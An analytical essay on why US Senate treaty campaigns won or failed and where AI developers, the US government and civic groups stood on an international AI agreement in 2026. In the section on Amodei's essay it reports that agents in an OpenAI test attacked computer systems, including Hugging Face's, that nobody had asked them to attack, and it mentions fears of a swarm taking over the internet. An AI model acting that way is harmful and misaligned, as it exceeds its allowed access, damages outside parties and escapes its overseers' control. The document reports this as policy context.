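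A week later, Lott proposed ten hours of debate and a vote by 7 October. The Democrats accepted after negotiating for 22 hours of debate and a vote on or after 12 October. Refusing would have been awkward because they had been demanding action for months. They also feared that the treaty would otherwise wait until the middle of 2001. Joseph Biden suggested that if the treaty had to fail, it was better for everyone to see who was responsible.

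Clinton and his cabinet now campaigned hard, but opponents countered each endorsement. Kyl responded to the White House's publicity about the Nobel laureates' support with a letter against the treaty from six former defence secretaries. When William Cohen, the serving defence secretary, spoke for the treaty, Helms read out what Cohen had said against a test ban as a senator.

The laboratory directors had endorsed the treaty but did more damage to its chances. On 7 October they testified that the programme for keeping weapons reliable without testing would not be complete until the middle of the next decade. One director also warned that other countries might carry out tests too small to detect. The next day they wrote that they were confident the programme would work if Congress fully supported it, but senators had already seized on their doubts.

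Kimball suspects that the laboratories stressed the difficulties partly to protect their budgets. They were less reliable allies than the chemical manufacturers had been in 1997.

The supporters also lost Lugar, who had championed the chemical weapons treaty. He declared against the test ban on 7 October and complained about the schedule. "Many senators know little about this treaty," he said. Michael Lubell, who ran public affairs for the American Physical Society, blamed the White House for spending more than two years avoiding Lugar and other Republicans interested in foreign affairs.

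A longer debate might have allowed the two sides to negotiate conditions, as they had in 1997. By 12 October, 62 senators had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, including many Republicans who opposed the treaty. But postponement required unanimous consent, and a handful of conservatives refused. The Congressional Record lists 48 votes for and 51 against, with Robert Byrd of West Virginia answering "present". Opponents had 17 more votes than they needed, so a better campaign in the last fortnight would almost certainly have failed too. Supporters would have had to start talking to Republicans by the spring, when Kyl did.

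### The Law of the Sea in 2012

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets rules for shipping and seabed mining, among other things. It is the clearest example of how a treaty fares when industry and the armed forces both support it, although it is not an arms treaty. President Reagan rejected it because of its mining rules. After other countries agreed to revise them, President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in 1994. Kelley and Pevehouse note that every president since then has listed it as a priority, and that at times more than two thirds of senators supported it.

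President Obama did not press for the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) until after the 2010 elections. *Neo-Isolationists Scuttle UNCLOS* (2015) blames this delay partly on the fight over his health care law. By 2012 the treaty's supporters included the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Petroleum Institute, military leaders and the secretaries of state and defence. On 28 June Thomas Donohue, the Chamber's president, offered the Foreign Relations Committee the Chamber's "strong support" and said that it represented more than three million businesses (*Testimony of Thomas J. Donohue*, 2012).

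The campaign ended less than three weeks later. On 16 July Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire wrote that they would oppose the convention, and Johnny Isakson of Georgia sent a letter of his own. With the 31 senators who had already signed, that made 34 opponents, and the Senate never voted on the convention. Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican who supported it, told reporters that when you need 67 votes "you count everyone very, very carefully". Alaska Public Media's *Law of the Sea Opponents May Have Enough Votes to Block Ratification* (2012) quotes her as disappointed with the latest names.

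Heritage Action (2012), the lobbying partner of the Heritage Foundation, said it had led the conservative push. The Daily Signal, the foundation's own news outlet, said the senators took their stand because they had heard from Heritage members and others. That may be true of some of them, but there is another plausible explanation for the last signatures. Newspapers were mentioning both Portman and Ayotte as possible running mates for Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, and neither would have wanted a quarrel with conservatives that month.

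The opponents also chose arguments that the endorsers could not easily answer. They told The Washington Times (2012) that the Navy had managed well for decades without the convention. Admirals who wanted the convention could hardly say that the fleet was unable to sail without it. The Arms Control Association's *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?* reports that opponents also objected to the royalties companies would owe and to possible environmental lawsuits.

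Portman and Ayotte conceded that protecting the Navy's rights and America's offshore resources was an admirable aim. But they objected, in a passage quoted by Petroleum News, that the Law of the Sea treaty's rules covered "virtually any commercial or governmental activity related to the oceans". The Chamber and the Navy had no special authority on how much power an international body should have. The chemical manufacturers were better placed in the 1997 debate over the Chemical Weapons Convention, because much of the opposition concerned the cost to their own plants.

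American companies also saw little harm from the United States staying outside the convention. It had been in force since 1994, and no new penalty was about to take effect.

### What the voting studies find

Political scientists have repeatedly found that conservatives are the most likely to oppose treaties. In their study of arms control in the Senate from 1960 to 2001, DeLaet and Scott (2006) found that conservatives were less likely to support arms control treaties. Jeong also cites their study as evidence that party has become more important. Kelley and Pevehouse report that Auerswald and Maltzman (2003) found conservatives more likely to attach reservations.

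Jeong studied whether senators follow opinion in their states. National polls include too few people from most states to measure state opinion directly, so Jeong used them to estimate how support for a treaty varied with sex, age, race, education and type of state, and then applied those estimates to each state's census figures. Finally, Jeong used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds that a senator votes yes. The conservatism score comes from each senator's whole voting record.

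| | New START, 2010 | Test ban, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Senators in the model | 97 | 94 |
| Effect of a senator's conservatism | −8.11* | −7.32* |
| Effect of state opinion, allowing for conservatism | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Effect of state opinion, ignoring conservatism | 1.49* | 0.87* |
| Correlation between conservatism and state opinion | −0.68* | −0.40* |

An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 99 percent level. A negative effect means that the senator was less likely to vote yes. Once Jeong accounted for how conservative a senator was, public opinion of the treaty in the senator's state added almost nothing to predicting the vote. The same was true among Republicans alone.

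By Jeong's estimates, support for New START ranged from about 57 percent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 percent in Hawaii and Connecticut. All 26 senators who voted no therefore went against the majority in their states. Jeong's conclusion that public opinion works indirectly, because voters choose senators who share their general outlook, is a generous reading of this vote. Less supportive states did elect more conservative senators, but that gave campaigners little help if even a 57 percent majority did not win a senator's vote.

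Leaders did not seem to change voters' minds quickly either. In CNN polls, Republican support for New START fell from 59 percent before Kyl announced his doubts in November 2010 to 50 percent a month afterwards. The fall was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The conservatism score also makes it hard to separate belief from party loyalty, because senators cast many of the votes behind it under pressure from party leaders. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that ideology alone cannot explain the opposition to New START, and that electoral competition and the growing distance between the parties explain it better. Portman and Ayotte's letter would fit that account.

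Kelley and Pevehouse studied delay rather than votes. They used a survival model to estimate how long treaties before the president or the Senate between 1967 and 2008 were likely to wait under different conditions.

- When the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee was one standard deviation more conservative than average, the Senate took nearly 40 percent longer to give consent.
- If Congress also had to pass a law to carry out the treaty, the wait was about 40 percent longer. An inspection treaty that reaches into private companies will usually need such a law.
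- Presidents took longer to submit treaties when their party held more seats. Raising the party's share of Congress from 35 to 50 percent added nearly three years to the predicted wait.

The last result is surprising, because a president with more allies should find a treaty easier to pass. Kelley and Pevehouse explain that he also finds domestic laws easier to pass and prefers to spend his time on those. The Law of the Sea Convention in Obama's first two years is an example.

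The paper's sample leaves out treaties between two countries, such as SALT II and New START, so its findings apply more directly to the test ban. The paper also estimates some of the delays at up to six years, but that calculation starts from a human rights treaty, the slowest kind. Arms control treaties did not take significantly longer than environmental ones.

*Brakeman or booster?* compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021 to identify which combinations of conditions accompanied support or rejection. It finds that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate, together with other factors, has contributed to the decline of arms control since the end of the Cold War.

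Neither Jeong nor Kelley and Pevehouse measured lobbying, so their results can't show that outside groups had no effect. They do suggest that a group is unlikely to move a senator whose whole record is against its position, but that it may influence the few in the middle, or a leader deciding whether a treaty is worth a week of the Senate's time.

### What the losing campaigns lacked

Neither popularity nor the number of distinguished supporters separates the winning campaigns from the losing ones. The test ban lost with about twelve editorials in favour for every one against, a slightly better ratio than the chemical weapons treaty had when it won. The campaign for the Law of the Sea also lost, though few treaties have had a stronger list of distinguished supporters.

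The clearest difference is how many senators were still open to persuasion when the main campaign began. Three days before the vote on the chemical weapons treaty, probably only about 14 Republicans were firmly opposed. Opponents of the test ban had 34 commitments a month before the vote, and opponents of the Law of the Sea treaty had 31 signatures before the last three senators announced their positions.

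The winning presidents also had time to make concessions, such as the conditions Clinton accepted in 1997 and the money Obama promised for nuclear weapons work in 2010. In 1999 the schedule left no time for concessions, and in 2012 the letters decided the outcome before the Senate had a resolution to amend.

Finally, supporters of both successful treaties could point to harm from delay. In 1997 the trade rules were about to take effect, and in 2010 American inspectors had been shut out of Russian nuclear bases for a year. Without the test ban, the United States would just continue the testing moratorium it had kept since 1992. Urgency also helps only the side that has the votes, and when Lott set a deadline for the test ban, its supporters had twelve days to undo five months of work by Kyl.

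## Where AI developers and civic groups stand

As of early December 2026, the Senate has no treaty before it that would limit or inspect advanced AI. The United States signed a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, but it does not restrict how capable AI models may become and is not before the Senate. President Trump has rejected any global scheme to govern AI, but developers and campaigners have begun to take positions on international agreement. Early positions can matter. The Chemical Manufacturers Association started backing treaty talks fifteen years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature.

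Developers who call for international cooperation mostly want common standards for testing models and reporting accidents. Fewer have asked for binding limits, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model or a government's right to block its release. A company could follow every testing standard and still release a dangerous model if nobody had the power to stop it.

### From a staff petition to the chief executives

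In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public request to the US government. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, the signatories asked the government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". They left open whether anyone should use these to slow AI development.

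The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some added personal comments that went further than the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Like the former officials who endorsed New START, the signatories supported the same short text with quite different degrees of conviction.

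Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an international AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In July he suggested a forum led by the United States that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries outside the forum would presumably lose access, much as countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention lost trade.

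By 22 September OpenAI was asking the United States to lead global work on technical standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). Governments would accept such work more easily than an inspection agency, and it would also require less of OpenAI.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that during an OpenAI test that summer, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

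His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

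Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Only the third would need anything like a treaty with China. Amodei said pacing meant that companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He stressed that it did not mean halting training.

By his reasoning, the third step matters more than its place at the end suggests. He wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security. He also thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If the American lead is shorter than that, democracies can safely take the full year or two only if China also slows down or is held back some other way.

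Three of Amodei's main rivals supported him within nine hours, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records their replies. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of these replies mentioned a treaty.

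Musk had signed a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause, but his support was still a surprise because he had not joined the industry's joint calls for a slowdown. He also had a business reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

### What Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for

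On 23 September Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council in New York, at a meeting France convened. Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, spoke by video. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes them as pleading with governments to set safeguards.

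Their specific requests were more modest than these warnings. The table combines that report with two others, ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*.

| Request | Made by | Would it restrict anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Common international standards, including for testing models | Both | Only if governments enforced them |
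| International reporting of serious safety incidents | Both | No, though companies would have to disclose more |
| Secure government and private channels for sharing incidents | Altman | No |
| Better ways to evaluate models and verify what they can do | Amodei | No, though limits would depend on them |
| Agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Yes, but only for this use |

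In the three reports, neither man asked for a pause, a cap on computing power, an international licensing agency or a treaty limiting how capable models may become. Amodei's ban on biological weapons work came closest to an arms control agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, so a new agreement would add the most if it made governments responsible for what AI companies let their customers do.

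Amodei's request for verification could only partly help with a future treaty, because testing a model can show whether it could help someone make a weapon but not whether a country is secretly training another model. Amodei called his embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could reassure Chinese officials about American companies if those officials trusted the evaluators. American officials would want the same access in China.

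Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Taken literally, this would prevent a company from releasing any model with even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, which is a far stricter rule than anything else he asked the council for.

Both men said their companies would slow down when they saw a threat. ABC News noted that both had released new models since their calls to pace the frontier. The releases did not break their promises, because neither had offered to stop releasing models. But they show how hard it would be for an outsider to tell whether a company is pacing itself, since nobody knows what it would otherwise have released.

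### Binding limits in American law

Anthropic has more readily asked for binding limits in American law than in an international agreement. In June Amodei wrote that AI models should have to be tested by outside experts and that the government should be able to block dangerous ones, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. In September Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, again called for a national testing law that would let the government block unsafe models. She also wanted the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China.

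In November, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into an outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit most resembles arms control, because it would restrict what a company may do before it has a product to sell. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

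*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. Critics often suspect that a company that asks for regulation wants weak federal rules in order to escape stricter ones. Amodei's positions count against that explanation, because such a company would have asked for the opposite. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and fears it more than Amodei does, supports both positions but still considers Anthropic's idea of responsible practice "woefully inadequate".

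Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while maintaining export controls meant to keep China behind. These goals are in tension because the controls could convince China that talk of safety is a cover for American dominance, though they could also give it a reason to bargain. At the Security Council, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, complained of powers that seek "digital hegemony", without naming them.

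### The other companies and investors

Google, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and Nvidia have said less about an international agreement than OpenAI and Anthropic have. Hassabis and Musk endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay in a sentence or two. Meta was not among the four companies whose leaders spoke up on 12 September, although its chief AI scientist had signed the July petition. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia took part in a White House meeting on 29 September about a voluntary safety accord. Meta, Nvidia, Google, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the accord, but Microsoft did not.

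Nvidia's interests differ from those of the companies that train models. It makes its money selling the chips they use, so a treaty that capped computing power could directly reduce its sales. The export ban that Anthropic supports would close part of Nvidia's market even without a treaty.

Some prominent investors were hostile to slowing down. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, accused Amodei of arguing for stopping open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and for concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, an investor who had served in the Trump administration, argued that China would catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

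Sacks's dare is a reasonable test of sincerity, but it doesn't fairly test whether a slowdown needs the government, because a company that believes everyone should slow down may still expect to lose customers, staff and influence if it does so alone. The July petitioners made this argument, and the chemical companies reasoned similarly when they asked for inspections of plants worldwide.

OpenAI accepted one visible cost when Altman said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) still lists profit among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with foreign competition and opposition from Trump.

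Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help preserve that lead, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Karpf's argument is a reason for governments to write the rules, and Amodei partly concedes this by asking for legislation.

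### The antitrust suit

American competition law also makes a slowdown risky for the companies. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to an Associated Press report that month, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

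*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the US government to waive antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Altman thought safety work need not wait for a waiver. They may have had different work in mind. A company can let evaluators in on its own, but if it agrees with its rivals on a maximum rate of progress, they risk being accused of restricting supply.

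Jointly calling for a law or treaty is much safer for the companies than privately agreeing to slow down. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to lobby together for government action, even when that action would reduce competition. If a law required every company to slow down, they would no longer need a private agreement. The suit gives the companies another reason to prefer binding rules to a voluntary pact, although it may also make their lawyers nervous about any joint statement.

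### The US government's position

The day before the Security Council met, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the country was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle AI, which he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution. At the council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He wanted each country to develop its own expertise and institutions, and international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices.

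Some American allies disagreed. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the companies were right that the world could not leave it to them to prevent a disaster. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and to seek a single set of global safety standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. Two days earlier, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control.

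China's position was less clear. Fu called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders, all of which a safety agreement might include. He also defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology and promoted open-source models. Open-source models would complicate any treaty that depended on controlling who has a model, because nobody can recall a model after others have copied it.

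The administration's alternative to regulation was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. The six AI companies that signed it promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

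On 3 December, the White House said the six companies in the accord had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Amodei welcomed the accord as a step towards the embedded evaluators he wants. It could also give companies some practice at being inspected, as the trial inspections of the 1990s did for chemical manufacturers. But it is voluntary and commits no other country to anything.

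The administration has been more willing to deal with China directly than through the United Nations. Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, with AI on the agenda. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The visit produced plans for a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei applauded this step in his November essay.

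The hotline is a small version of the secure channels for sharing incidents that Altman had requested the day before. It doesn't limit what either country may build. Presidents can usually set up such a channel without Senate approval, so it won't show how senators would vote on a treaty. It could still make a later agreement easier if each government learned to trust the other's reports.

### Money in the 2026 elections

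People in the AI industry have also spent heavily on American elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

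Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are not official OpenAI policy. They still make the company's position harder to determine, because its president was funding opposition to strict state laws in the same period that its chief executive was asking the United Nations for safeguards. Brockman also represented OpenAI at the White House on 29 September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026).

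Both groups were mainly fighting over domestic rules, above all whether states may regulate AI. Winning with help from either group does not mean a senator has taken a position on a treaty with China. A senator who opposes state laws as a burden on business might accept an international agreement that also bound foreign competitors, while a supporter of strict state laws might not trust China to comply.

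### Campaigners for stricter rules

On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, about AI legislation. They argued that voluntary promises cover only what the companies agree to, and asked for mandatory government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that would leave states free to do more.

The signatories included AI safety groups, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, which work mainly on other issues. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, also signed, as did Common Defense, a progressive veterans' organisation much smaller than the American Legion or the Veterans of Foreign Wars. The individual signatories included Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored his state's AI safety law.

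This coalition was broad, but no trade association, union or church signed the letter, so it had a narrower reach than the Citizens Committee of 1963. The letter also did not mention an international agreement. Its signatories agreed on what Congress should require of American companies, but some of them might disagree about a treaty.

The Future of Life Institute, which signed the letter, has gone further in its own campaigns. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded to the week's events at the United Nations by demanding that every country license AI systems before development and again before release, and make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous work, in particular recursive self-improvement. Companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements would lose access to a country's market.

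Aguirre asked each country to impose these rules itself, which would avoid the need for a treaty but could leave gaps wherever a government refused. Countries that adopted the rules might close some of those gaps by shutting out companies that broke them, because a developer in a permissive country would then have to follow the rules of any large market where it wanted to sell.

The institute and Anthropic are closer on recursive self-improvement than their language suggests. Aguirre wants to halt it, while Amodei wants a speed limit that would prevent AI from taking over the process completely. Both proposals would require someone to define how much of the research an AI may do and to check that companies stay below that level. They disagree more about whether the companies can be trusted. Amodei thinks his company can build very powerful AI safely with enough time and oversight, while Aguirre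 says the companies have already lost control of their products.

On the day of the Security Council meeting, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, unveiled a stricter proposal, a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). As domestic legislation, it would not bind Chinese developers. Six days later, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). This blurs the distinction between the two terms, so an opponent could now claim, wrongly, that Sanders wants to ban all AI.

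### Churches, former officials and the public

Some of the most explicit support for an international agreement came before the events of 2026. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty to regulate how people develop and use AI. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI. They wanted a list of forbidden uses and strong enforcement.

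Former American officials have also supported strict limits. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signers included Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama; and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump.

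The signatories are an unusual combination, and Mullen has the kind of military reputation that supporters of the chemical weapons treaty and New START sought. But the signatories endorsed a prohibition without saying how countries would agree on it or check that others were complying. A retired commander could sign such a statement and later oppose a particular treaty because its inspections were too weak.

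The institute has also tried to show that the public agrees with it, surveying 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four percent thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until they had proved it safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

These results come from a group that campaigns for a ban, and the 64 percent combines people who would wait with people who would never go ahead. The question was also about whether anyone should build superhuman AI, not whether the United States should make an agreement with China. That difference mattered in Gallup's 1950s polls on nuclear testing, where support for stopping was far lower when the question left out other countries.

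Public concern grew in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Berkowitz reported a surge of anger among voters and in Congress, and noted that data centres were already unpopular. Two days after the November elections, the Future of Life Institute responded to the Senate results with a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning". The institute had an interest in reading the results that way, and voters had not been choosing between candidates for and against a treaty.

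## How AI developers could help or sink a treaty

Chemical companies helped win Senate approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, partly by telling senators that they could accept its terms. The heads of several AI developers now say they want international rules, so supporters of an AI treaty may hope for similar help. How much they get will depend on what the treaty would require developers to give up. For example, a company that endorses a ban on using AI to design biological weapons may still oppose limits on its next model.

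### What the chemical industry gave senators

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) ran trial inspections before the vote and reported that its members could tolerate them. AI developers could hold trials too, and they have made a start by admitting some outside evaluators. But the companies agreed to admit those evaluators, whereas a treaty's inspectors might include Chinese nationals. AI secrets are also easier to steal. A spy who learned how a chemical reactor worked would still have to build a plant, while one who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the product itself.

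In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) draw lessons for AI from five sets of agreements on weapons and sensitive exports. They accept that countries may have good reason to keep model weights and some algorithms secret. One answer they mention is hardware that alerts an international authority when it detects unauthorised code or unusual connections between chips. If engineers can make this hardware reliable, inspectors could check how a company uses its chips without reading its code.

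The Senate may also limit what inspectors can take away. One of its 28 conditions for ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis, and Krepon and colleagues feared that China, Russia and Iran would copy the rule. Senators would probably want conditions and side payments for an AI treaty as well, and a ban on inspectors removing model weights is an obvious condition to expect.

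The CMA could answer complaints about cost because inspections and forms were cheap for its large members. AI developers could say the same of inspections but not of a delay. For example, a developer with sales of $40 billion a year might spend $50 million on inspections, about an eighth of one percent of its sales. If a treaty also delayed a model by a year and the developer lost $10 billion in additional sales as a result, that loss would be 200 times the cost of the inspections. The loss would be smaller if rivals had to wait too, since the developer would keep some customers it might otherwise have lost to them.

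AI developers should have little trouble getting meetings with Republican offices. Hillier, in *Capitol Hill Climbing*, a personal newsletter, reports that eight of the largest technology companies, including OpenAI, spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. But they could lose that access, as the CMA did when Republican aides stopped meeting its lobbyists in August 1996, after the treaty had become an election issue. Developers also differ in their standing with each party. A Republican who distrusts Anthropic for backing candidates who favour stronger safeguards might listen to Google or SpaceX.

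Supporters of an AI treaty would find it harder to use jobs as an argument. Chemical plants employed people in many states, so a senator could present a yes vote as good for local industry. AI developers employ far fewer people, mostly in a few cities. Data centres are more widely spread, but they need few staff once they are running, and many of their neighbours dislike them. Most of the local jobs they create are in construction and electrical work, which a cap on computing power would threaten, so the jobs argument would be most useful to opponents of a cap.

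### Limiting a product that companies sell

The main objection to the comparison is that the chemical treaty banned a product American companies had stopped making, while an AI treaty might limit the developers' core business. The armed forces also want advanced AI, whereas in 1997 they no longer wanted chemical weapons. The chemical industry had nineteen years between joining the talks and the Senate's vote, but Amodei has warned of serious dangers within six to twelve months.

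Some researchers have similar doubts about borrowing from other treaties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the system for controlling nuclear weapons took decades to build and still has significant gaps. It also cites Vermeer's comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that none was a perfect model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, shows scholars taking ideas from bodies as different as the UN's civil aviation agency and its panel on climate science, which they can do without believing that AI closely resembles aviation or the climate.

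*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds a strong analogy between the chemical treaty's controls on precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, and controls on computing power. Both precursors and chips are physical goods with many lawful uses, and a country needs them to make the dangerous product. Chips may even be easier to track, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. But the analogy is about what inspectors can check, not whether the companies would want them to check it.

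The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a useful precedent for whether AI developers would support a treaty that limits their own products. It restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which companies were selling in large quantities. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell substitutes. The Senate approved the protocol in 1988 by 83 to 0, and Congress later amended the Clean Air Act to ban the chemicals, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes. A company can therefore support limits on its own product if it has something else to sell. Under a cap on AI development, developers could still sell their present models and build new services on them, but their investors expect much more than that.

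### Who would gain and who would lose

Proposed treaties fall roughly into three designs. The table shows how companies' interests would probably divide under each. These judgements are based on what the companies sell and have said. None of the companies has endorsed a treaty text.

| Treaty | Likely to gain | Likely to lose | Probable lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse ban: forbids particular uses of AI and sets common tests | Large developers that already test their models | Small developers and those that release open-source models | Most large developers for it, some open-source companies and investors against |
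| Inspection treaty: opens computing facilities and models to inspectors | Developers that fear their rivals will cheat | Cloud companies with secretive customers, perhaps chip makers | Divided |
| Cap or halt: limits or stops the development of more capable models | Developers already in the lead, if the limit preserves their position | Companies trying to catch up, chip makers, builders of data centres | Most of the industry against, a few developers perhaps for a cap that also binds China |

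A misuse ban most resembles the chemical weapons treaty. No developer depends on revenue from helping people design germ weapons, so a ban would cost little in sales. Common tests could save developers money by replacing different tests in each country. Open-source developers would find compliance harder, because they can't withdraw a model or monitor its use once others have copies.

Such a ban might pass easily and achieve little. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union violated it with a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people. The outside world learned the programme's true size only when two of its scientists defected. A ban on misusing AI that relied on governments' own reports could fail in the same way.

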